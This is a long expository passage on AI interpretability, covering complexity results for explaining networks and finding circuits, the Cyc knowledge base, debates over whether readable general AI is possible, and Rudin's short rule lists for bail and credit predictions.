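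- Smallest sufficient reason: what is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? The job alone does. Savings and a clean record together also guarantee approval, and neither does so alone, but that reason is longer.
- Checking a reason: does a proposed set of inputs guarantee the decision? Savings alone do not, because they bring only 2 points.
- Counting: if some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? Without a steady job, only one of the four does.

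Finding a smallest sufficient reason by brute force means trying every set of inputs with every way of assigning values to the others. That makes 27 combinations for three inputs and about 206 trillion for 30. For a linear classifier, it is faster to rank the inputs by how much each one supports the decision, then test the top one, the top two, and so on. In a network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so a single ranking isn't enough.

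| Question | Decision diagram | Linear classifier | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

For coNP-complete problems, the "no" answers are quick to check, since one counterexample shows that a reason is not sufficient. Theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, because even checking a proposed answer is hard. The #P-complete problems are hard counting problems.

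Neural networks are hard to explain in these proofs partly because their neurons can act as logic gates. ReLU(1 − x) swaps 0 and 1, which is NOT, and ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is AND. Such neurons can be combined to reproduce any logical formula, so a method that quickly explained every network would also quickly solve any problem posed as a logical formula. Training on photographs or text does not produce networks like these.

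The table also shows that two kinds of model usually called readable can be hard to explain. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree, and exact counting is #P-complete for linear classifiers. However, a computer can count quickly for a linear classifier if the weights are small whole numbers, and can always approximate the count quickly. Neither is true of networks. Which of the two simpler models is easier to explain depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues also showed that, under a further standard assumption and with limits on the precision of the weights, the minimum-change question is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of six.

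They don't claim this is the right definition of interpretability. The table measures how easily a computer can correctly answer a question about one decision, and a computer could do that even for a linear classifier too large for any person to follow.

### Searching for circuits

Questions in mechanistic interpretability are more about neurons than inputs. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed these questions in the same way in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They define a circuit as a subset of the neurons in a multilayer network. A circuit is sufficient if it still gives the network's output when all the other neurons are switched off.

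| Question | For one given input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a chosen set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which sufficient circuit has at least one neuron it cannot do without? | polynomial time | open |
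| Which neurons respond to one list of inputs and not to another? | polynomial time | open |

("NP-hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.)

The search remains intractable even when it is restricted to shallow networks and small circuits. A small Pythia model has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and almost half a million triples. Adolfi and colleagues' proofs indicate that no method can avoid this kind of growth on all networks.

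Fast methods also cannot guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed margin of the smallest sufficient one. For example, if the smallest has 50 neurons, no fast method can guarantee finding one with at most 60. Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out fast methods that get within any percentage the user chooses, and fast methods that use random choices and are right with high probability.

Less ambitious questions are easier to answer. Suppose an investigator switches off neurons one at a time until the output changes, then switches the last one back on. The neurons still on give the right output, but would fail without that last neuron. Adolfi and colleagues call this set a quasi-minimal circuit. Finding one in a network of 100 neurons takes at most 100 tests, though the circuit can include many neurons that contribute nothing. The survival question also becomes manageable if the chosen set is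 small. A set of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, which a computer can test.

It is also easy to find neurons that respond to a given list of inputs, which fits the evidence that single neurons are easier to interpret than whole computations.

Researchers do find circuits in practice. A well-known program by Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time, as long as the network's behaviour hardly changes. It runs in polynomial time, so it can't solve the hard problems in general. Adolfi and colleagues think it gives interesting results because it is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would also explain why such circuits often contain unnecessary parts and fail on inputs outside the test set.

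### More than one correct circuit

A search for a circuit can also find several correct answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. Two neurons, A and B, both copy a single yes/no input, and the output is yes if either neuron is on. Each neuron gives the right output with the other switched off, so A alone, B alone, and both together are all sufficient circuits. Even the smallest circuit isn't unique, because A and B tie. If ten neurons copied the input, 1,023 of the 1,024 possible circuits would be sufficient and ten would tie for smallest.

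Real models contain this kind of redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on Llama 2 7B in which several circuits write the answer at the same time. It also describes how the choice of method affects what an investigator finds. In the two-neuron example, an investigator who damages one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, while one who starts with both damaged and repairs one at a time would conclude that both do.

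Méloux and colleagues looked for competing explanations of small networks trained on logical functions, where they could list every candidate. They found that a single network had several circuits that made no errors, and that a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched what happened inside the network when the researchers intervened on it.

One circuit can have two interpretations. Let x and y each be 0 or 1. One neuron computes ReLU(x + y), another computes ReLU(x + y − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. The output is 1 if exactly one of x and y is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two descriptions of this circuit are correct for all four inputs. In one, the circuit counts the ones and subtracts 2 if there are two. In the other, the first neuron detects "at least one", the second detects "both", and the output means "at least one but not both".

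*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits that share few parts. This is possible because a model adds up many contributions, and different selections of them can have nearly the same total. If 30 connections each contribute something between −1 and 1, there are about a billion selections, but their totals all lie between −30 and 30. On average, about 18,000 selections fall within each interval of width 0.001. Differences that small don't change the model's decision if it has some margin. The proof only shows that competing circuits exist, so it doesn't settle how often they would mislead anyone.

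*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured this in three families of pre-trained language models. It took groups of neurons like those used as demonstrations in Cammarata's essay and tested every subset. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is more worrying for anyone who wants to use circuits as evidence for a regulator. It varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make, and the conclusions about circuits did not hold. The resulting circuits also weren't functionally interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of the same thing.

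How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study molecules, cells and organs without asking which level is real, and interpretability researchers could likewise choose whichever description helps them control outputs or detect deception. This seems right when the descriptions are compatible, but it helps less if two circuits give the same predictions on every test prompt and different predictions on a new one.

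A stricter test can sometimes rule out all but one of them. In the two-neuron example, forcing A on while the input is "no" changes the output to "yes". A circuit that contains only B would wrongly predict no change. Forcing B on rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way. These two extra experiments leave only the circuit with both neurons, revealing the redundancy that the smallest circuit omits.

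### Turning a network into a tree

Most of the questions in Barceló and colleagues' table are easier to answer for decision trees, so one might try converting the network into a tree. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to do this without changing any output, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for ReLU networks.

A ReLU neuron outputs its sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed pattern of neurons that are on and off, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a linear formula in the inputs. The decision tree checks whether each neuron's sum is positive, one neuron at a time, and each leaf holds the formula for one on/off pattern.

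Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to approximate y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. (The neurons used a variant of the ReLU that shrinks negative sums instead of setting them to zero, but the method is the same.) Four yes/no questions give 16 leaves. Many are impossible, because x can't be below −1.16 and also above 0.32, for example. Five remain:

| Range of x | Network's output |
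|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This is a complete and faithful explanation that anyone can read, and it exposes the network's faults. The network didn't learn that the curve is symmetrical, since it gives 0.64 for 1 and 0.88 for −1. It is also very inaccurate outside the training range, giving about 32 instead of 100 for an input of 10.

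Each extra neuron can double the number of leaves in the equivalent decision tree, so a first layer of 64 neurons allows up to 2⁶⁴ leaves, or about 18 quintillion. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) presents the same fact as an advantage of networks, because M neurons can represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. When the tree is that large, the network is a far shorter description of the same function.

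Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, keep the tree small by building only the branches that the training data reach. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes, compared with about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years for an earlier method they tested. But the tree has no branch for a pattern of neuron activity that the training data never produced, so the branch must be added when an unusual input produces that pattern.

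Even a tree of manageable size may be hard to read, because each question concerns a weighted sum of all the inputs, which for an image could mean thousands of pixels. Monke and colleagues accept that their trees may be too complex to understand, and instead use them to calculate how much each input matters. Limiting each question to one input can make the tree much larger. The rule "at least 11 of 21 answers are yes" fits on one line, but a tree that asks about one answer at a time needs at least 705,432 leaves to express it.

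Conversion therefore doesn't get around the hardness results. Questions about a tree can be answered quickly relative to the tree's size, but that doesn't help if the tree is astronomically larger than the network. This partly supports the argument in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that the difficulty comes from what a model has learned and not from its being made of matrices, since rewriting a function in another form doesn't remove its complexity. The conversion doesn't rule out, however, that a system trained or built differently could have equal ability while computing a simpler function.

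### Limits on perfect explanations

Some recent theorems concern the length of an explanation, whatever its form. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes the same function. It proves that any explanation shorter than that program must be wrong for some input. This is nearly true by definition, because a shorter explanation without errors would itself be a shorter program for the same function.

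The theorem also supports pessimism less than it seems to. It shows that a complete explanation can't be shorter than the shortest program that computes the same function, but that program may be far shorter than the list of weights. Nanda and colleagues' network had hundreds of neurons, yet "add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary" describes its intended output exactly. Nobody knows how long the shortest program would be for a language model.

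*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) shows that an AI that predicts a complicated world well can't have explanations that are both short and completely faithful. Suppose that describing a typical correct output takes 1,000 bits, even for someone who knows the input, and that an AI predicts the output well enough that only 200 more bits are needed to specify it. A completely faithful explanation of the AI's predictions, together with those 200 bits, would be enough to reconstruct the output, so the explanation must be roughly 800 bits long on average.

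This is a mathematical version of Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons, and it applies equally to a system of readable rules. The paper recommends looking for useful explanations that are not completely faithful.

### Whether trained networks are easier

The hardness proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks may not be worst cases. Training is also NP-complete in the worst case but works in practice, so explanation might too. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes circuits easy to find, though they think the evidence so far is against it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested whether six published circuits preserved the model's behaviour, were confined to a small part of the model and had no unnecessary parts. Circuits that people had written into a model by hand met these criteria, while those found in trained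 transformers met them to varying degrees.

Some of the problems classed as intractable may still be solvable in practice. Questions about a single input are often NP-complete, and engineers have built programs that solve many practical NP-complete problems quickly. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating circuit questions into a form that these programs accept. This approach is not available for finding a small circuit that works on every input.

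But the comparison with training is limited, because a wrong explanation can be harder to detect than a failed training run. A developer can see that training has failed because the loss stays high, whereas a wrong explanation can fit every prompt in the test set. A study by He and colleagues found that simple estimates from 100 prompts led to false claims 38% of the time when the truth was close to the threshold. Checking an explanation on all inputs can be as hard as finding it, so someone using a heuristic that often works may not know whether it has worked in a particular case. The successes also cover little of what models do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that most circuit-finding methods explain the choice of a single token, and that behaviour that develops over many tokens is still hard to explain.

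Adolfi and colleagues recommend looking for properties of real networks that would make the hard questions easy, such as having only a small number of neurons that could matter. A designer can impose such a property before training starts, but someone investigating a finished network can only hope it is there.

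## Cyc and the limits of hand-written knowledge

One way to keep a system readable is to have people write every part of it. The largest attempt to do this for general knowledge is Cyc, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 and worked on until he died in 2023. His team wrote common-sense knowledge by hand as statements in formal logic. Apart from some minor components, Cyc contains no neural networks. If it is still hard to understand, neural networks can't be the only thing that makes AI systems hard to interpret.

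### Facts too obvious to print

In *CYC-O*, a 1994 WIRED interview, Lenat recalled noticing in about 1983 that almost every branch of AI was stalling because its programs lacked common sense. When he told one medical program about the reddish spots on his rusty car, it concluded that the car had measles.

Lenat first planned to encode encyclopedia articles, but his team soon decided that Cyc needed the knowledge encyclopedias leave out because writers assume every reader has it. Lenat (1995) gives the examples that people must be awake to eat and that we can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts. Another example is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

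To find such facts, the staff read ordinary text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's knowledge. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a horse that someone leads into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff would then make the fact as general as they could, for example by replacing "horses" with "animals", and write it in Cyc's logical language, CycL. In ordinary logical notation, a rule about parents looks like this:

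∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

It means that for any x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y. Most of Cyc's rules hold only by default, so Cyc can store exceptions to them, and exceptions to those exceptions.

Sometimes one general rule replaced many specific ones. Cyc would have needed on the order of 100 million rules to tell apart every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, such as mice and moose. The team instead gave it the biologists' classification and a single rule, that two groups share no members unless one contains the other.

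### Why the parent is smiling

Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Nobody has entered the answer, so Cyc has to derive it from six general rules:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing, so the person knows that the daughter is walking.
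3. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy.

Cyc assumes that the person is not smiling and combines statements until it reaches a contradiction, which shows that the person is smiling. A user who asks why gets the steps in stiff but readable English, along with the source of every rule.

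The logic is sound, but the rules are only usually true. If each of the six rules held in 95% of cases, independently, the chain would hold in about 74%. Cyc often builds arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99% of the time, again independently, such an argument would hold only about 37% of the time. So a person can follow and accept every step and still have little reason to trust the conclusion.

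### Thirty million statements

By 1995, the staff had put 100 person-years into Cyc and written about a million statements using roughly 100,000 concepts, according to *CYC*, a report on the project from that year. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a history of the project, gives later totals of about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is roughly $7 and eight minutes of work per statement.

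Lenat expected people to write Cyc's knowledge by hand only until it had enough common sense to learn by reading. Eventually, he thought, it would also run its own experiments. In 1990 he expected the reading to begin by about 1995, and in 1995 he expected it within ten years. In 2001 he predicted that Cyc would know as much as a typical person by 2007. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he spoke of the "doneness" of Cyc and said that most of the knowledge left to add was about particular fields, such as finance or cancer. Cyc still had not begun to learn on its own by reading.

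Cyc found paying users. Lenat's company, Cycorp, built a database of terrorist groups and attacks for the US government, and a system for the Cleveland Clinic that turned questions about heart patients into database searches. According to Lenat, the clinic's system needed about 120,000 new statements, but 95% of the statements it used to answer questions were already in Cyc. This is the best sign that a shared store of common sense saved work. However, Liu concludes that all known commercial uses relied on standard methods that companies such as Oracle and IBM also offered, and finds no evidence that common sense gave Cycorp an advantage.

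### Why Cyc did not learn to read

Cyc could turn its logic into English by filling in templates. Translating English into logic is much harder because English leaves so much unstated. In 2006, a Cycorp system for doing this got about half of its logical statements right, and in 2023 people were still checking every new rule. Cyc therefore never grew much faster than its staff could work.

Lenat started with hand-written knowledge because he thought a system can learn only at the edge of what it already knows, so no program could learn common sense from nothing. Large language models are a strong counterexample, since they start from random weights and learn a great deal of common sense from text. Lenat and Marcus considered the models of 2023 unreliable and proposed using them and Cyc to check each other's conclusions. They also hoped that language models would translate English into CycL.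 Liu points out that this hope conflicts with Lenat's long-held view that such translation takes common sense and that neural networks have none.

Speed was another obstacle. CycL can express sentences such as "Ukraine hopes that the U.S. believes that Putin plans to attack", but nobody knows a fast general method for reasoning with such statements. Cycorp added more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, each fast on one type of problem. For example, to determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, one reasoner checks a prepared list of the places that contain Austin instead of working through a long chain of locations. The general theorem prover, which could in principle attempt any question, ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, so Cycorp turned it off.

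Outsiders could hardly test Cyc, so it is hard to tell how much of its failure came from the idea and how much from Cycorp's execution. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that other researchers may have been lukewarm about Cyc because it was a closed system. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat 1950 2023*, describes it as "awesome in its scope, and unwieldy in its implementation". Still, four decades of funded work was a fair trial of writing knowledge by hand, though it didn't test whether readable knowledge could support general intelligence if someone found a faster way to produce it.

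### What a reader of Cyc can follow

Cyc is far more readable than a neural network in one respect. Its explanation of an answer is the reasoning that produced the answer, so the two match. Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, had to use error nodes to fill the gaps in their graphs of a language model's reasoning.

The system as a whole is harder to understand. Reading 30 million statements at one every ten seconds would take about 42 years of full-time work. The reader would still not know what Cyc might conclude, because a single step of reasoning can produce tens of billions of new statements. Ruling out a particular conclusion is harder still. No procedure can find everything that follows from statements in a logic as expressive as CycL, and Cyc stops searching when its time runs out, so an argument for a conclusion may still exist even if Cyc doesn't find one. He and colleagues found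 the same imbalance in neural networks.

Statements that are clear individually can also lead to false conclusions when combined. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue is still a statue after it has melted into slag. The staff had entered the rule that bronze stays bronze whether solid or liquid, but hadn't thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape. To stop rules from clashing, they sorted the statements into contexts, such as the beliefs of one religion or the facts of one period. By 2010 Cyc had over 20,000 contexts in a hierarchy, some of them 50 levels deep, and a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right one. One former employee described duplicate systems written 20 years apart, with no indication of which still worked. Liu warns that such accounts, which come from an online forum, are unverified.

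### As readable as a sorting algorithm

Cyc may be hard to grasp only because it is a heap of facts. If so, a program built on a few good ideas could be easier to understand. Johannes Mayer, an alignment researcher, uses quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, as his model. It picks one item, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then does the same to each side. Given 5, 2, 8, 1, it might pick 5, put 2 and 1 on the left and 8 on the right, and then sort the left side into 1, 2. Every round puts the chosen item in its final place, so the list must end up sorted, however long it is. Flint's imagined engineer could not get this assurance from a network that had merely passed its tests.

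Mayer accepts that a generally intelligent program would be far more complex than quicksort, but he is fairly sure that someone could write one with the same property. Its builders would assemble it from components made of smaller components, down to short sets of instructions that each had one clear task. A person who understood a piece could then work out how it behaves inside a larger one. The builders would already have everything that interpretability researchers try to recover afterward. Mayer is baffled that none of the 20 to 40 alignment researchers he had talked to suggested this. He also sees a danger that people might learn to build such an AI shortly before they learn to give it safe aims.

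This is a good account of what modular design could provide, but nobody has written even a rough version of the program. Quicksort is also an unusually easy case because it needs no knowledge of the world.

### Tires are usually black

In 2025 another alignment researcher, Steven Byrnes, asked where a readable AI would store a fact like "tires are usually black." If programmers wrote it into the code, they would also have to write in everything else the system needs to know, and the code would become too large to understand, as Cyc did. The system could instead learn the fact itself. Its code could then be short and clear, but so is the code that trains a language model such as GPT-3. What the system learned would have no labels, so someone would have to work out what each piece represents.

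A system's parts, its whole and the rule by which it learns can therefore differ in how readable they are:

| System | Individual parts | The whole | Source of its knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort | readable | readable | needs none |
| Cyc | mostly readable | too large for one person | people write it |
| Large language model | partly readable, after much work | not readable | a short, readable learning rule |

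In an earlier exchange with Byrnes, Mayer had granted that a learned model of the world would be hard to read because of its size. He hoped that people who fully understood the learning program could make it give what it learned a clearer structure, much as programmers make code easier to follow by avoiding arbitrary jumps between lines. He also pointed to modular addition, where the rotation method that a network learns is much harder to follow than the obvious one-line program.

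Byrnes answered that the one-line program contains no unlabelled numbers, and that nothing able to handle the real world will be like that. For recognizing images, he thought it was fairer to compare a network with 100 million weights to a five-million-line program with a million meaningless variable names. The program would be easier to understand, but not by much.

One reply to Byrnes's question described a middle option, in which the learning program might store its concepts in a known format. Researchers would then at least know what kind of thing each entry was, even if there were a billion entries. That would be a gain, because researchers who use SAEs have to guess the format.

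### Names the computer does not use

Even a small model with a name on every part may be less readable than it looks. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), Wentworth uses a well-known causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect a person's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. The computer doesn't use the names, so the model would work exactly as before if someone replaced them with random strings, but a reader could no longer tell what it described.

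Wentworth argues that interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. Labeling a node "tree" doesn't show that the node tracks trees, and checking whether it does is as hard as it is for a neuron. He thinks it may be lucky that neural networks are ahead, because they make people's ignorance obvious.

The example of Cyc's melted statue supports him. The names "bronze" and "statue" looked clear to the staff, but Cyc could infer only what its rules allowed, and the rules covered only part of what the words mean. Still, people used the same names to enter questions and read the answers, which helped to keep the names tied to their ordinary meanings. A system that formed its own concepts from camera images would not have this advantage.

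Byrnes agreed with the main point but thought the title went too far. A model that solves a problem with five unlabelled numbers is plainly easier to interpret than a network that needs 5,000, but neither is readable if the figures are a trillion and a quadrillion. Another commenter expected flexible probabilistic models to need about as many numbers as neural networks, except where people already understand the process well enough to simplify it or the data are too noisy to support anything more detailed.

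A critic raised a different objection, pointing to large symbolic models that people already build and use. Unity is a game engine that simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan calculates how light falls on a scene, and GLEAMviz simulates epidemics. Each may be too complex for any one person to understand, but a group can still understand it because people designed it and can extend it as their own understanding improves. A team can also check whether a part's name is accurate by testing what the part does.

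Byrnes accepted that such models are useful but thought that anything simple enough to interpret would be too simple for general intelligence. The examples do leave out much of what makes the world hard to describe. A renderer contains general laws of optics, but someone else has to supply every object in the scene, whereas Cyc's staff were trying to write down the objects as well.

### Whether the matrices are to blame

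In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn went further, arguing in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that substantially more readable alternatives to neural networks probably don't exist. The title refers to the large blocks of numbers that hold a network's weights. Readers contested all four of the essay's arguments.

The first is that general intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, connected units. Animals became smarter by growing more neurons or, where weight mattered, as in flight, by packing smaller ones closer together. In AI, neural networks took only a few years to overtake programs that specialists had spent decades writing. Commenters replied that evolution proceeds in small steps and doesn't select for readability. A computer's transistors are also simple, connected units, and people run readable programs on them. These replies show that this history doesn't rule out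 a more readable design, but they don't describe one.

1a3orn also argues that ordinary neural networks are the easiest to study of the brain-like systems anyone knows how to build. A computer carries out their calculations in a fixed order, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. Biological neurons fire at different times, and measuring the strength of even one connection can take a lot of work. One commenter suspected that the timing was a minor detail, and noted that nobody has had a working artificial system of that kind to interpret. Another, who had studied the brain for years, thought that at the level of whole regions it was easier to understand than a trained network, because its long-range wiring is mostly fixed before birth.

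The most important of the four arguments is that large models are hard to interpret because the world they describe is complicated, not because they are made of matrices. People write about almost everything, so any model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would need an equally complicated picture of the world, whatever its design. Cyc fits this claim, since it has no giant matrices and still nobody can understand all of it. But two examples count against the stronger claim that neural networks add no difficulty of their own. The modular-addition network took a lot of effort to explain even though its task can be stated in one line, and Cammarata's image classifier became easier to interpret without any change to its training images. The world's complexity sets a minimum length for a complete explanation, and the way a network stores its knowledge can make that explanation much more work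 to find.

One commenter illustrated the difference by imagining a version of ChatGPT that a huge team had written in Python. It would contain a chess program, an algebra package and a giant list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. If someone changed that entry to Canada, penguins would start appearing in its poems about Canada. The list would have to be long because there are so many facts about the world, but people could find an entry and change it.

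Another reader argued that if researchers can translate a network into readable form, people could have aimed for that readable program directly. 1a3orn answered that such a program can exist even if people can't find it by aiming for it. For example, a network can be converted into an equivalent decision tree, but methods that build trees directly might never arrive at that tree. A third participant replied that tree-building is an especially crude method, and expected a readable design to take longer to develop, but not impossibly long. Neither side could point to a general system that people had built by designing it in readable form.

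1a3orn's last argument is against calling neural networks "inscrutable". An astronomer in 1600 who complained about the inscrutable movements of the stars would have steered students away from the tables of measurements that Kepler used to discover his laws. 1a3orn concludes that the mystery is in people's understanding, not in what they study. A critic found the comparison weak because astronomers cannot choose how planets move, while engineers can choose how to build an AI. The tables also recorded something that follows simple laws, whereas a network's weights are the system itself, which 1a3orn doesn't expect to be simple.

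Several commenters proposed a compromise in which the AI's model of the world remains unreadable but a separate, much smaller part holds its values. 1a3orn welcomed this division but doubted how far anyone could take it in a capable system. In the exchange with Mayer, Byrnes raised the harder problem that the values have to refer to things in the unreadable part. For example, the difference between advising a person and manipulating one matters a great deal for safety, but researchers could know exactly how the system stores its concepts and still not know which actions it counts as manipulation.

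## Short rule-based models for bail, credit and medicine

Cyc became too large to follow because its builders wanted it to cover everything people know. Many important decisions, such as whether to grant bail or a loan, call for only one prediction about one person, based on a short list of recorded facts. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that a model small enough to fit on an index card usually makes such predictions as well as a complicated one, so people should use models they can read.

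### Explaining a black box or replacing it

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to follow or its owner keeps it secret. Developers often respond with a post-hoc explanation, usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argues that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched what the black box computes, it would be the same model in readable form, and nobody would need the black box. A defendant can't tell whether the explanation is wrong about his own case.

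Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs can mislead. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica imitated its scores with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so including race can help a model imitate the scores even if COMPAS never uses race.

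Rudin's argument works best against explanations of a whole model. A partial explanation can be faithful without being able to replace the model. For example, tests by He and colleagues on five chat models supported the claim that one direction controls refusal, but that claim couldn't replace any of the models. The argument also doesn't show that an accurate readable model exists for any given task. Rudin makes that claim separately and supports it with examples and a theory about noise. She proposes that regulators ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least make organizations report how well readable models perform.

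### Three rules for predicting re-arrest

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, tested this claim against COMPAS. They used ProPublica's records of 6,907 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored before trial in 2013 and 2014. Within two years, 46% of them faced a new charge. A program called CORELS searched for a short list of rules to predict who would, and typically found this one:

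1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

For a 22-year-old man with two prior offences, the first rule doesn't apply because he is over 20. The second does, so the prediction is yes and the remaining rules don't matter. If he were 23, none of the first three rules would apply and the prediction would be no. He can check this himself, and he can object if the court has miscounted his offences.

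Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts and, for each part, tested a list built from the other nine. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a yes. Each test group had about 690 people, and in a group that size chance alone typically shifts the accuracy by almost two points, so the lists and COMPAS were about equally accurate. Eight other methods, including random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees), did no better. Even a list that used only age and prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. But none of these models is good, since predicting no for everybody would have been right 54% of the time.

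COMPAS also takes more work to use because, according to Rudin, it requires more than 130 factors. If people entered 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake. However, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore good evidence against paying for a secret score, but weak evidence about neural networks.

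A readable list can still be unfair. Both the CORELS lists and COMPAS wrongly predicted a new charge more often for Black defendants than for white ones. None of the best lists used race, even when the search allowed it, so the gap had another source. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more prior crimes, 4.4 compared with 2.6. Because the list is public, critics can see which facts produce the gap and argue about whether courts should use them.

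### Searching for the best list

Gradient descent can't find a list like this, because it works by making tiny adjustments and a rule is either in the list or not. CORELS instead compares whole lists by a score, where lower is better:

score = share of training cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

Here λ was 0.005, so an extra rule was worth including only if it corrected at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 of the 6,217 people. The second term makes shortness part of the goal, whereas Flint complained that ordinary training selects only for performance.

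The search used about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18–20", which can form about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five. CORELS avoids checking most of these because the first matching rule decides each case, so later rules can't correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 34% of cases wrong, for a score of 0.34 + 0.015 = 0.355. If another list begins with two rules that already get 35% of all cases wrong, its score will be at least 0.35 + 0.01 = 0.36, whatever rules follow. CORELS therefore discards every list that begins with those two rules, which removes 1.7 million lists even if we count only those with up to three more rules.

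CORELS also uses other shortcuts to reduce the number of candidates, such as dropping any rule that correctly classifies too few people to offset the penalty for adding it. Once it has checked or ruled out every list, it has proved that no list built from these conditions scores better on the training data than the one it returns. The proof doesn't extend to new cases, but developers of neural networks lack such a guarantee even on the training data, since another training run might always reach a lower loss. Rudin reports that the search took under a minute on the Florida data.

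Finding the best list is computationally hard in the worst case, and the work grows quickly as the lists get longer. Angelino and colleagues also used 46 conditions to predict whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped. With λ at 0.04, the best list had two rules and the search took 0.6 seconds. With λ at 0.0025, the best lists had six to ten rules and the search took about 27 minutes.

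A similar search can produce scoring systems, which add up whole-number points. Doctors already use hundreds of these, mostly written by hand. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build one that way. A program called RiskSLIM found a scoring system that predicts arrest within three years of release. It has five terms, including one point for having at least two prior arrests, one point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and minus one for release at 40 or older. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%. RiskSLIM allows only whole numbers from −10 to 10 and penalizes every term.

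### Predicting loan defaults

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a public contest to build an explainable model of loan risk. It supplied about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit, with 23 facts about each, and asked entrants to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. According to Rudin, FICO told entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it. Her team entered a readable model instead and won an award.

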